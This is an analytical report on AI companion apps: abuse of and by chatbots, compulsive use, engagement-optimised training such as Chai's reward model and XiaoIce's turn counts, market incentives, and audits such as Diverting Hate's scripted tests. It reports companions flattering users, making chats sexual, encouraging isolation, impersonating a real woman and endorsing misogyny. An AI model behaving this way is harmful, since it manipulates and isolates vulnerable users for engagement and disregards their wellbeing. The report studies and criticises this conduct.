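# AI companions built for abuse and for compulsive use: harms, market incentives and public reaction

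## What companion apps are, and how abuse and compulsive use enter their design

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or character that the user can have a continuing relationship with. Replika, which the developer Eugenia Kuyda created in 2017, gives each user a companion to design and talk to. On Character.AI, users write and publish characters and chat with the ones other people have written. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, puts Character.AI's audience at an estimated 20 million people a month. It also reports 11.3 million visits in January 2026 to Chub AI, a character site that attracts users who want fewer restrictions.

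Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define AI companions more broadly, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designers intended. Their definition includes ChatGPT when someone uses it for company. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about design, because a company that sells a virtual girlfriend has either decided how it responds to insults or chosen not to consider the question.

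### How the product works

Every current companion app runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can play almost any character, so the app specifies one in a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that gives the character's name, temperament and manner of speaking, and often its relationship to the user. When the user sends a message, the app typically combines the system prompt, the recent conversation and the new message into one long document, from which the model generates the next reply. The document usually also includes details the app saved from earlier chats, such as a birthday, a sister's name or last week's quarrel, which is how the companion "remembers" them.

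Users also shape the character. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* reports that Replika's users, half of whom are women, choose whether it is a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner, and can set its appearance, including its age. Character sites usually use "character cards", small files that describe a personality, a style of dialogue and a relationship. In an example from McGlynn and colleagues, someone writes a card on Chub AI and posts it on Reddit, and a stranger then loads it into a third program that runs a different company's model. Nobody in that chain controls the whole product, which makes it harder to say who designed what.

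Model training and content filtering both bear directly on abuse. Developers tune models on human ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and please users even when they are wrong or it is bad for them. Sycophancy is plainly a defect in a search tool, but McGlynn and colleagues argue that in a companion it is hard to tell apart from the product working as intended, since customers come for support. Content filters usually check messages one at a time, so they can catch a forbidden phrase but miss an hour of steady humiliation in which no single message crosses the threshold.

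Replika charged $7.99 a month for voice chat in early 2022, and Character.AI also sells subscriptions. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy after lawsuits from families who blamed the platform for teenagers' suicides and self-harm (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told subscribers that billing would continue for the time being. A character that walks out when the user insults it, or suggests going to bed at two in the morning, interrupts the use that a subscription depends on. Companies that tune their products for engagement (minutes, messages or sessions) therefore have a commercial reason to leave such interruptions out.

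### How the subject reached the public

On 18 January 2022 the technology site Futurism published Bardhan's *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (2022), a report on Replika users who insulted their chatbots, acted out violence against them and posted the results on Reddit, sometimes to boast. One man described a routine of insulting his Replika and apologising the next day. Fortune covered the story within a day in Taylor's *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (2022), which reported that the app had about 7 million users and that no known study had looked at how such abuse affects the person who commits it. Both articles included two guesses that people still argue over, that abusing a chatbot is practice for abusing a partner and that it releases anger without hurting anyone. (In Fortune both came from the same Reddit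 user.) The headlines left out Bardhan's observations that most of the Replika chats people posted were affectionate, that many Reddit users were appalled by the abusive ones, and that moderators deleted the worst of them. The posts could show that the behaviour existed, but not how common it was.

### Who abuses whom

Bardhan's article also described users in tears over Replikas that offered love and then withheld it, nearly the reverse of its headline. People have conflated the two kinds of case in public debate ever since, though they raise different questions.

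The researchers Bardhan interviewed said that a chatbot cannot be a victim when a user abuses it, because it is not conscious. Knox and colleagues likewise count only harms to humans. On that view, the worry is about the user's own habits and about carry-over, where the way someone treats a chatbot changes how they treat people.

An app can accept abuse or invite it. It accepts abuse if it lets a user insult, threaten or degrade the character without refusing, objecting or ending the chat. The man with the insult-and-apologise routine, for example, said that the pleasant conversations resumed the next day. An app may accept abuse in one reply and object in another. Taylor noted that a Replika could answer mistreatment with "stop that", a mild objection. An app invites abuse if it offers or advertises characters or scenarios whose purpose is to be abused. The clearest case is Chub AI, which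 according to McGlynn and colleagues suggests "domestic abuse" as a standard category for its characters, though a character in that category might play the abuser rather than the victim. The difference matters for blame, because a company may accept abuse without having considered the problem, whereas someone had to decide to offer that category.

When the character abuses the user, the target is a person. McGlynn and colleagues call this "chatbot-driven" abuse, meaning that the chatbot starts it without particular prompting, for instance by sending unwanted sexual messages or behaving coercively. The philosopher Robert Sparrow told Bardhan that a bot's insults or threats could do real harm to users who have depression or have come to depend on the bot emotionally, and that the people who design the bots are responsible. Such abuse can occur without malice, because a model trained on thousands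 of stories about jealous lovers can imitate their behavior.

Some users act out abuse with a chatbot's characters as fiction. The user sets the scene and may play the aggressor, the victim or a narrator, while the model writes the other parts. McGlynn and colleagues call this "chatbot-simulated" abuse. They avoid the word "roleplay" because they think it makes the conduct sound harmless, and they warn that such scenes can desensitise users and serve as rehearsal. They base this warning on the immersive, personal nature of the medium and on concerns others have raised about virtual-reality pornography, so it is a reasonable hypothesis, but the effect has not yet been measured. One objection is that novels and films are full of violence that their audiences do not go on to commit. A chatbot, unlike a novel, responds and adapts to the user, but only evidence can show whether that difference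 matters. Scenes that sexualise children raise separate legal questions.

These categories can overlap or be hard to tell apart. McGlynn and colleagues cite a notification in which a companion suggests that it and the user "roleplay something fun", and they class it as potentially both unwanted sexual contact and an invitation to simulated abuse. A user's stream of insults may express real anger or follow a script he enjoys, and the chat log can be identical in either case. Filtering is difficult for the same reason, because a "no" may be a character's line in a story or a user's real request to stop.

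The research is also split along these lines. McGlynn and colleagues narrowed 2,345 studies to 16 and set aside work on men's abuse of chatbots as related but outside their subject. Their study is therefore informative about how chatbots affect women and girls, but it contains little about the abuse of chatbots that made headlines in 2022.

### Heavy use, compulsive use, dependence and addiction

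In ordinary talk, "addiction" can mean at least four things. Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses an app. A housebound person might chat with a Replika for four hours a day and be glad of all of it. Compulsive use is use that a person has trouble limiting despite wanting to or despite harm. Knox and colleagues compare this to handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit, which satisfies one desire and defeats another. Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot for comfort so much that being without it causes distress, even if the person uses it for only twenty minutes a day. Behavioural addiction is the clinical term for a severe and persistent pattern that resembles drug addiction but involves an activity.

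The number of hours someone spends with a companion is a poor guide to whether their use is compulsive. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's review of the field, retells the case of a 50-year-old man who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on the same idol. His sleep and work suffered, although he spent only about two hours a day with them, as long as many people spend watching television.

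Researchers have not agreed on terms for problematic AI use. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" used interchangeably. One of the studies, from 2025, treats dependence on AI as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year holds that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. Vasiliu proposes a pyramid with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. He also writes that dependence need not involve loss of control or clear impairment, which makes it an odd fit for the middle level. Readers can interpret a headline figure about "AI dependence" better if they check the survey questions, because some are about relying on ChatGPT for homework.

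The usual checklist for behavioural addiction, by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, has six signs, which *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) briefly defines. The examples below come from *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), which studied teenagers' posts about Character.AI, and *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which analysed posts from seven Reddit communities.

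- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, even when they are doing something else.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel. Teenagers described chatting to manage stress, sadness or anxiety.
- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal: bad feelings follow when use stops or shrinks. One Reddit user reported anxiety whenever they were offline and away from their AI boyfriend.
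- Conflict: use interferes with the rest of life, or with the person's own wish to stop. Some teenagers wrote that they neglected responsibilities, friends and self-care.
- Relapse: the person quits or cuts down, then returns. Some teenagers returned to the same level of use or a higher one.

Applying the list to companions is not straightforward. The study of teenagers filed "feeling attached to bots" under salience, while Agarwal and colleagues relabelled tolerance as "attachment to chatbot". The same feeling therefore counts towards different signs in the two studies, and arguably it belongs to neither, since attachment is what a companion app sells. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* reports, from two standard questionnaires, that these two signs, a third of the checklist, do not pick out people with a problem. It also criticises the reuse of criteria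 for drug addiction to define new behavioural addictions. The finding concerns social media, but it might carry over to companions, since new couples also think about each other all day and want more time together. Conflict and relapse seem to be more telling signs, because they describe a person failing to do what they want or need to do.

Vasiliu found no entry for chatbot addiction in either of the two main diagnostic manuals. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The ICD-11 entry for gaming disorder suggests what a chatbot diagnosis would require. *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* summarises its core criteria as loss of control, increased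 priority, excessive use despite negative consequences, and functional impairment. Time spent is not among the criteria. People may be suffering even without a recognised diagnosis, but its absence means that every published rate of "chatbot addiction" depends on a cut-off that researchers chose themselves.

### Which evidence can answer which question

Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if people end up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. This standard is demanding, and they describe their own causal claims as hypotheses that still need testing. Most of the available evidence addresses easier questions.

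Builders' statements and publications can show what they intended and what they measured. They are the best source on motive but a weak one on consequences. Researchers also test apps by opening accounts and sending prepared messages. These tests can show that an app accepted or invited abuse on a particular day, but not how often ordinary users seek it out.

Chat logs and user posts come closer to ordinary life, but they are a skewed sample because people post what is funny, shocking or painful. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, took posts from the very large Character.AI community only if they had a popularity score above 25, and they inferred signs of addiction from the text without examining anyone. Such material is good for learning what kinds of things happen and what words people use, but not for estimating how often those things happen.

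Only experiments test cause directly, because they randomly assign people to one version of a chatbot, another version, or none. They tend to be short and mild, since no ethics board would let a researcher assign someone to a year of cruelty or dependence. Surveys can estimate how many people report trouble stopping, and interviews can show how that trouble feels to them. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek out companions. Most of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed have this weakness, because almost all relied on surveys and most of those surveyed people only once. More than half of the studies sampled university students.

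Court files can contain internal company documents and a detailed record of the last months of one person's life, which surveys do not collect. Until a court rules, a complaint is one side's allegation, and even a proven case does not show how common such cases are. Opinion polls, user protests and new laws can be strong evidence of what people fear or will tolerate, even while the question of harm is still open.

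## What builders say about engagement and money

Builders of companion apps have been fairly open about wanting longer chats and more frequent visits, because the engineers and investors who read their publications like to see those numbers rise. The builders say very little about abuse in their papers, filings and interviews, so its role in the business mostly has to be inferred.

### Microsoft's count of conversation turns

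Microsoft launched its companion chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that its designers judged it by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting, which was 23 for XiaoIce. At each turn, the software chose whether to go on chatting or bring in a skill, such as recommending a song, and the designers aimed to maximize the expected number of turns.

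The team knew this count was easy to inflate. A bot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people come back to it. Useful skills end a chat sooner but make the user trust the companion more. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged the count over one to six months, hoping to reward lasting attachment rather than tricks.

Even the long-term version does not show whether the chats were good for anyone. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on the same chatbot, reports that the longest single session in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, and treats such sessions as a sign of XiaoIce's value to users. A session that long could equally mean that the user was unable to stop.

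XiaoIce is also an example of a company that chased engagement without courting abusive users. To design a personality for the messaging service WeChat, the team collected conversations from millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether their messages contained things like swearing and bullying. Most of the desired users were young and female, and the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. (A character who is always affectionate may, of course, put up with a lot.)

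### How Chai trained a chatbot to keep people talking

The most detailed public account of engagement training comes from Chai Research, whose app lets users make characters and chat with them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open language model that is tiny by today's standards. They trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

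The team then used the behaviour of the app's own users to tell good replies from bad ones, because paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, and raters are not especially good at judging what will hold someone else's attention. The app's logs supplied 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of what the user did next. The team labelled a reply 1 if the user kept talking and 0 if the conversation ended soon afterwards. At first the user had to send only one more message for the reply to get a 1, and later the team required two. A separate label used the retry button, which asks the chatbot for a different answer. A reply got a 0 if the user had pressed the button to replace it.

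A second and smaller model, the reward model, learned to predict these labels. Given a possible reply *r* and the recent conversation, it estimates

R(*r*) = P(*y* = 1 | *r*, conversation so far),

where *y* = 1 means that the reply "worked" by whichever label the team had chosen. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, here with N = 4.

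When a user says at midnight that they are tired, a companion app might wish them good night or ask what kept them up. If past users tended to answer such questions and to leave after a good night, a system that selects replies to prolong conversations will ask the question, even if nobody at the company wrote a rule to keep users awake.

Generating sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but each doubling of the number of candidates also doubled the cost of running the chatbot. One second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%. The team stayed with four candidates.

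Irvine and colleagues tested the method with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. The first round compared conversation length over about twelve hours. The more promising reward models went on to a thirty-day test with groups of at least 10,000 new users, which also measured retention, the share of users still returning. The table shows the thirty-day results for three reward models, each compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

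| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 out of 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% gain makes that 130. The error margins of the two larger retention gains overlap, so it is unclear whether the combined target beat the retry button alone. The model in the first row differs more clearly from those two, since it lengthened chats the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that annoyed people seems to have mattered more for retention than prolonging the conversation.

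The team also tried training on star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. These models lengthened conversations by less than 10%, far less than the models trained on whether people kept talking. That may be because 84% of the ratings were the maximum, which left little to learn from. Using ten times as much behavioural data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5. An app with many users therefore has an advantage in making its chatbot harder to leave, because it can collect more of this data.

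The paper's abstract claims conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its results is about 54%, and a few numbers are still "X%" placeholders. The randomised design is sound, though, and few companion companies have published anything comparable.

Irvine and colleagues do not discuss insults, refusals or harm to users, but their labels are relevant to all three. If a character objects to a user's insult, the objection gets a 0 if the user leaves or presses retry until a meeker reply appears. A reward model trained on enough of these cases would steer the chatbot away from objecting, even if nobody at the company had thought about abuse. It could also steer it towards objecting, if users found an argument more interesting than submission. The published results do not show which happened.

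### What Chai has disclosed since

According to CHAI's public engineering timeline, in May 2023 the company began adjusting the chatbot itself, rather than only choosing among its replies, to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". Within the previous few months, it had found that the longest chats did not bring the best retention. In June it scaled up a reward model, trained on 100 million signals, to reduce retries and lengthen sessions. It adopted newer training methods in 2024 and 2025, and claimed engagement gains of 20% and 15%. In November 2025 it started work on much larger models "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime", and a month later it reported that both had risen by 25%.

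These are a company's claims about itself, published without sample sizes or error margins on a page that also recruits staff, but they are useful as a statement of its aims. In a 2025 funding notice, CHAI listed a rise in average session time from 60 to 90 minutes among its achievements. A press release carried the same year by the Ohio television station WFMJ advertised that CHAI's users spent 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users spent in theirs, which is almost three times as much.

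By July 2026 the company was also talking about welfare. In PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a press release written as an interview, founder William Beauchamp said the company's safety system was meant both to delight customers and to protect their long-term wellbeing. The same release calls CHAI "the most engaging social AI" and gives no measure of wellbeing to compare with the company's screen-time figures.

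### Four small developers

Much smaller businesses have the same incentives. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, June 2026) draws on interviews with four people who had built companion or roleplay platforms, mostly alone.

Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks in Paris. Free users get 10 messages a day, and subscriptions cost $12.49 or $24.99 a month. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," he said. Anyone can spend time designing a custom character's looks for free, but they see a demand for payment when they click "create". If a user goes quiet for several days, Seewa automatically emails them a message based on their last conversation. Campo's example was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" He can read every chat on the site, although Seewa told users that their conversations were encrypted and private.

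Unlike builders who limit messages, Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January, lets free users send as many as they like. He charges instead for longer replies, more personas and several chats at once with the same character.

Minh Luong, the London developer of OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that the impulse in the business was to "just maximise engagement". His average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. If those figures are right, the top 1% accounted for only about 7% of total time on the platform, so OpenCharacter's traffic did not depend on a few extreme users. The figures don't measure how many of those people wanted to cut down.

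All four businesses were competing in a market that Character.AI had just disrupted by banning teenagers from chatting with its characters. Many young users asked for alternatives on Reddit. Luong said he found his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers. Colley put the age of his core users at 16 to 25. He said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Campo keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting Seewa.

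Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the roleplay app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, was the most direct about safety and profit. "If you just look for money, then you drop all guardrails," he said of the sector, and called this irresponsible. He and his wife read flagged content themselves. He also thought stronger age checks would drive users away.

The four developers' account of why they built these features is believable, because people seldom invent unflattering motives for themselves. But four developers who agreed to talk to reporters are not a representative sample of the industry, and Seewa had fewer than 400 users and about $100 a month in recurring revenue, the equivalent of eight basic subscriptions. Their account also doesn't establish whether the features work, and Campo called turning free users into paying ones "the ugly part".

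### What it is worth to keep a subscriber

Builders care so much about churn, the share of subscribers who leave in a given period, because it affects how much each subscriber pays in total. Seewa's lower price is $12.49 a month. If, hypothetically, 20% of subscribers cancelled each month, the average subscriber would stay for 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 months and pay about $62. Cutting monthly churn to 15% would raise the average stay to 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 months and the total to about $83.

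Revenue per subscriber rises by a third because five more people in every hundred stay each month. The calculation assumes constant churn and leaves out the cost of running the service, but it helps explain why a company might write an email that says "I miss you".

Many companion apps earn their money differently. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of how apps answer users who say goodbye, found that six popular ones relied on a mix of subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the companion app Talkie and its Chinese version Xingye, disclosed its own mix in a draft document for its Hong Kong stock listing. In the first nine months of 2025 the two apps took in $18.8 million, 60% of it from advertising. About 1.4 million people paid, spending an average of roughly $5 each over the nine months, less than half of Seewa's monthly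 price. Total revenue came to about ten cents a month for each of the apps' roughly 20 million monthly users.

An app that earns ten cents a month per user needs a very large audience. MiniMax records advertising revenue when someone views or clicks an ad, so longer sessions, which have room for more ads, can bring in more. Subscribers pay the same however long they use the app, so the company gains from their long sessions only if those sessions make them more likely to renew or upgrade.

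Long sessions also cost money, since the model has to generate every reply. MiniMax reported that running its models made up more than 90% of its cost of sales in each year, and that cost of sales was 77% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Those figures cover the whole company, including its video and business products, so they do not show Talkie's own margin. But they suggest that the most profitable subscriber may be someone who chats moderately and renews for years. Campo's limit of 10 free messages saves computing costs as well as pushing people to pay.

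### How large the market is

Estimates of the market's size vary widely, and no audited total exists. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, put Character.AI's revenue at $30 million a year in 2025, before its bankruptcy. *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) cites a newer estimate of Talkie's audience from the research firm Unique. MiniMax stopped reporting its chatbot revenue separately this year.

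| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, yearly revenue, July 2026 | over $100 million | The company's press release, via PR Newswire |
| Talkie and Xingye, revenue, January to September 2025 | $18.8 million | Listing document from MiniMax |
| Talkie and Xingye, monthly users, same months | 20.1 million | The company's count of devices and accounts, from MiniMax |
| Talkie alone, monthly users, October 2026 | about 11 million | Outside estimate by Unique |
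| Character.AI, yearly revenue, 2025 | $30 million | Outside estimate by Sacra |
| UK companion sector, revenue, 2024 | about £1.3 billion | Ada Lovelace Institute estimate, via The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| UK visits to 110 companion sites, per month | 46 to 91 million | Analysis linked to the same estimate |

The British revenue figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The three companies in the table together earn roughly a tenth as much worldwide. The table omits Replika, PolyBuzz and many smaller firms, but their British revenue is unlikely to make up the difference. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society, probably counted a much wider range of products. The Bureau does not explain the method, so the figure is a poor guide to what apps like Replika or Talkie earn. The forecast of 32% growth a year for four years, which would roughly triple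 the total, starts from the same uncertain figure.

The traffic estimate counts visits, so one person who opens a site every day adds about thirty visits a month. The upper end of its range is also twice the lower end. The larger of the two Talkie figures includes the Chinese app, so the gap between them is not evidence that Talkie's audience collapsed.

### Why a company might tolerate or sell abuse

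Refusals can drive customers away. In the subscription example, a policy that pushed monthly churn back up from 15% to 20% would cost about $21 per subscriber. It is not known whether having characters object to insults would raise churn by anywhere near that much. None of the builders discussed here has published a test comparing characters that object to abuse with characters that don't, although an A/B test like Chai's could measure the difference in a month. Fancsiki's remark about dropping guardrails comes closest to an admission, but he was talking about safety rules in general.

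The second reason is competition. When Character.AI became stricter, other developers began recruiting its users almost at once. OpenCharacter let people connect their own language models, including ones without safety training that, in Luong's words, would "pretty much say anything". PolyBuzz has advertised its chats as "Free, Private, and Unrestricted". A company that makes its characters object to cruelty may therefore lose some users without reducing cruelty overall. But most known departures from Character.AI followed an age ban, and teenagers wanting their companions back is weak evidence that people who abuse characters would also leave a stricter app.

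When users make the characters, a company can tolerate abusive ones at little expense. PolyBuzz claims more than 20 million characters, far more than any staff could write. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of several companion apps, found that they reward users for making characters, and for making popular ones, with in-app currency that costs the company next to nothing. Such a scheme would also reward the maker of a popular character designed for abuse. The company would then be promoting abuse as well as accepting it, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

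Removing those characters, by contrast, requires paid moderators or a filter that will sometimes delete harmless ones. The Bureau reviewed dozens of platforms and found characters built around incest, bullying, coercion and self-harm. In several of its examples, the character threatens or manipulates the user, so the commercial argument applies to abuse by chatbots as well as abuse of them.

### Pressures in the other direction

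App stores can cut off a product's main route to its customers. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie worldwide after media reports alleged that its characters had sent sexualised messages to minors. Talkie was once MiniMax's biggest source of revenue, according to Reuters' *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), and two years earlier its removal would have threatened most of the company's income. Apple had also privately threatened in January to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and had rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

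CHAI published its press release about its safety system while Apple was reviewing the CHAI app. The company did not say what had prompted the review, but it said the whole team had worked from nine to nine on a Saturday to ship the new system, which suggests how much Apple's approval mattered to the company.

Apple's interventions give companies little reason to stop adults from insulting fictional characters, because the Talkie case concerned children and the Grok case concerned sexual images of real people. Browser-based sites can avoid the app stores altogether. Those that sell subscriptions still need a payment firm, which can drop them if it thinks the content is a legal or reputational risk. Free sites are less exposed to pressure from app stores and payment firms.

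Sam Geisler, a partner at an American law firm, told the Bureau that courts should treat companion chatbots as products with foreseeable harms, and that basic safeguards should include session limits and prompts to take a break. But lawsuits put the most pressure on companies large enough to be worth suing. Character.AI restricted teenagers' access after several lawsuits and later went bankrupt. A developer with eight subscribers is unlikely to be sued, so legal pressure on big platforms may move some users to services with less moderation. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represented a bereaved mother against Character.AI, described the competition for that company's former users as a race to the bottom.

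Every builder has a reason to avoid losing customers over the long run. A character made for cruelty may keep one customer and repel several others. Beauchamp gave a version of this reason for moderating what users create, saying that no single user should be able to spoil the experience for the rest. The XiaoIce team expected easy tricks for raising engagement to backfire over months, and Chai's retention results suggest the same. To that extent, a company and its customers both have an interest in a product the customers like.

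The overlap is only partial, because retention counts people who want to quit and cannot as well as people who are glad to stay. Rising retention therefore cannot prove that a product is good for people, nor can a builder's admission of maximising screen time prove that it harms them. Chai's experiment randomly assigned thousands of people to more and less engaging versions of the same chatbot for thirty days. A few questions at the end about sleep, mood and whether they had tried to cut down would have tested for harm directly, but Irvine and colleagues report only how long people talked, how often they pressed retry and whether they came back.

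## Tests of whether apps accept or invite abuse

Companion companies have published very little about how their characters respond to abuse. Academics, campaign groups and journalists have audited the apps by reading the companies' rules, searching their catalogues of characters, or chatting with the characters under invented identities.

### What the rules and menus allow

Over five months ending in March 2026, McGlynn and colleagues worked mostly from documents, studying companies' public policies and existing research, and also interviewed 15 specialists. They sort abuse into four types by what the chatbot contributes. In the first two, the chatbot starts the abuse or acts it out with the user. "Chatbot-enabled" abuse has a victim outside the chat, as when a chatbot advises a stalker. "Chatbot-normalising" abuse covers replies that excuse or endorse violence against women and girls, as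 well as failures to challenge derogatory language. This type would seem to include a companion that meekly accepts sexist insults.

McGlynn and colleagues kept 16 studies from more than 2,300, only 12 of them academic, and conclude that researchers fail to recognise such violence as a harm at all. So few were kept partly because the search paired any mention of chatbots with words as general as "harm" and "dependence", which was bound to bring in many papers on other subjects. The limitations of the 12 academic studies are more concerning than the small number kept. Half of them study Replika, only five had passed peer review, and nine rely on data from 2023 or earlier, when companion apps ran on much weaker models.

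The clearest invitation to abuse in the study is on Chub AI. People who create a character there choose tags for it, and the standard choices include "domestic abuse", "sexual violence", "violent rape", incest and several labels for sexualised children. The site's rules tell users to "Abuse the bots, not each other". Chub AI says it moderates conversations with characters as little as it can beyond legal requirements and harm prevention. Its moderators check that each character's tags are accurate, but nothing restricts what the tags may describe.

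The executive summary of *Invisible No More* attributes a similar menu to Character.AI, but the study's chapters and a screenshot from February 2026 place those tags on Chub AI. The team did document a gap in Character.AI's rules. The company bans pornography, sexual harassment and graphic violence, but its public documents do not address rape or incest in stories, or explain whether the model should ever break off an abusive scene. Its terms make users solely responsible for what they submit. McGlynn and colleagues call such terms "works of fiction" where violence against women is concerned. However, a company may give its model private instructions that are stricter or looser than its public rules.

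Of these three companies, only Replika has said publicly that its character should object to mistreatment. Its developers gave the model extra training to teach it to "stand up for itself" and to call discriminatory behaviour unacceptable. They say this worked "reasonably well in short contexts", but some people talk to Replika for years. Replika also sorts messages into five classes, one of which is "insult", so it has at least a rough way to detect abuse. The company does not explain what counts as an insult.

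### Characters written to be abused

For *Character Flaws*, analysts at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters that were live at the end of January 2025. They found about a dozen user-written characters that portrayed Black or Jewish people in dehumanising ways, seemingly so that users could abuse them. At least three were versions of George Floyd, the Black American whom a police officer murdered in 2020, and users had left racist comments under one of them. No site had more than 50 hateful or extremist characters among its tens or hundreds of thousands.

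Scenarios that sexualise children were far more common. Graphika counted more than 10,000 such characters from their labels and descriptions, without chatting to them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, probably in large part because its rules are permissive, but also because its labels make the characters easy to count. Creators have a reason to disguise these characters on sites that ban them, so a search there will miss more.

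Many listings also display a running total of chats, which was 4.5 million for one abusive scenario on JanitorAI. This total is a limited measure of demand because it counts chats, not people, and doesn't distinguish users who opened the character once from those who returned every night. Only chat logs can show what users typed.

### Three apps and four scripted men

Listings also show little about how a character behaves once a chat begins. For *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse* (2026), Diverting Hate, a nonprofit that works against online radicalisation, tested this by posing as four different men on Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI and sending 102 prompts in all. The first man was lonely and had stopped contacting his friends. The second wanted his companion to become "Jess", a real woman who had turned him down. The third gave eight commands that stripped the companion of its personality,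 opinions and limits. The fourth claimed that women treat dating as a marketplace and are incapable of loyalty.

| Scripted man | Character.AI | Kindroid | CrushOn.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely and withdrawing | Urged him to lean on other people, then promised to stay forever | Approved of his withdrawal and ended by calling his human relationships a "charade" | Told him he needed nobody else and made the chat sexual |
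| Wants "Jess", who rejected him | Fully adopted the role after three prompts, then said she was "maybe" wrong | Objected that it was not Jess, but later said she was wrong | Adopted the role at once and made it sexual by the second prompt |
| Demands total obedience | Agreed to every command | Refused to be controlled | Agreed to every command in increasingly sexual language |
| Says women are disloyal | Disputed the claim, then comforted him | Disputed the claim, then comforted him | Partly agreed, then told him his critics were afraid of the facts |

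Of the four scripts, the demand for obedience comes closest to abuse of the character. Kindroid's companion, April, told the user "I'm not yours to own" and called one of his requests dangerous, which shows that a commercial companion can set limits under pressure. None of the scripts centred on insulting or threatening the companion, so the test is more informative about control than about verbal abuse.

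Diverting Hate concludes that sycophancy in a companion sold for intimacy "erases consent by design". The Jess script is the best evidence for this, because all three apps agreed to play a real woman without her permission and then explained away her rejection of the man. April first asked whether the man had done something to make Jess feel like a mistake, but when he asked directly whether Jess had been wrong to reject him, April called the rejection "a stupid, blind mistake". Kindroid refused to be controlled, which counts against such a general conclusion.

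According to Diverting Hate, the apps' resistance collapsed in the fourth script once the man presented his belief as hurt feelings. After Character.AI and Kindroid had disputed his claim that women are disloyal, he said that this chat was the only place where nobody would call him a misogynist for how he felt. Character.AI answered that he was not a misogynist "for feeling hurt", and Kindroid said much the same about being frustrated. These answers are weak evidence of a collapse, because both comfort the man without agreeing with his claim, and a sensible friend might give either. CrushOn.AI did endorse his view, but it had shown little resistance before then.

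The design also makes it hard to tell why any reply softened. The 102 prompts average 8.5 for each combination of the three apps and four scripts, about enough to run every script once on each app. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run might have gone differently. The fourth man made his emotional appeal only after the companions had challenged him, so the length of the chat could have caused the change instead of the appeal. Replika's developers claimed success for their own training only in short exchanges. Sending a neutral message at the same point in a second set of chats would have helped to separate the two explanations. The test also didn't include a general assistant such as ChatGPT for comparison, which might have given the same answers.

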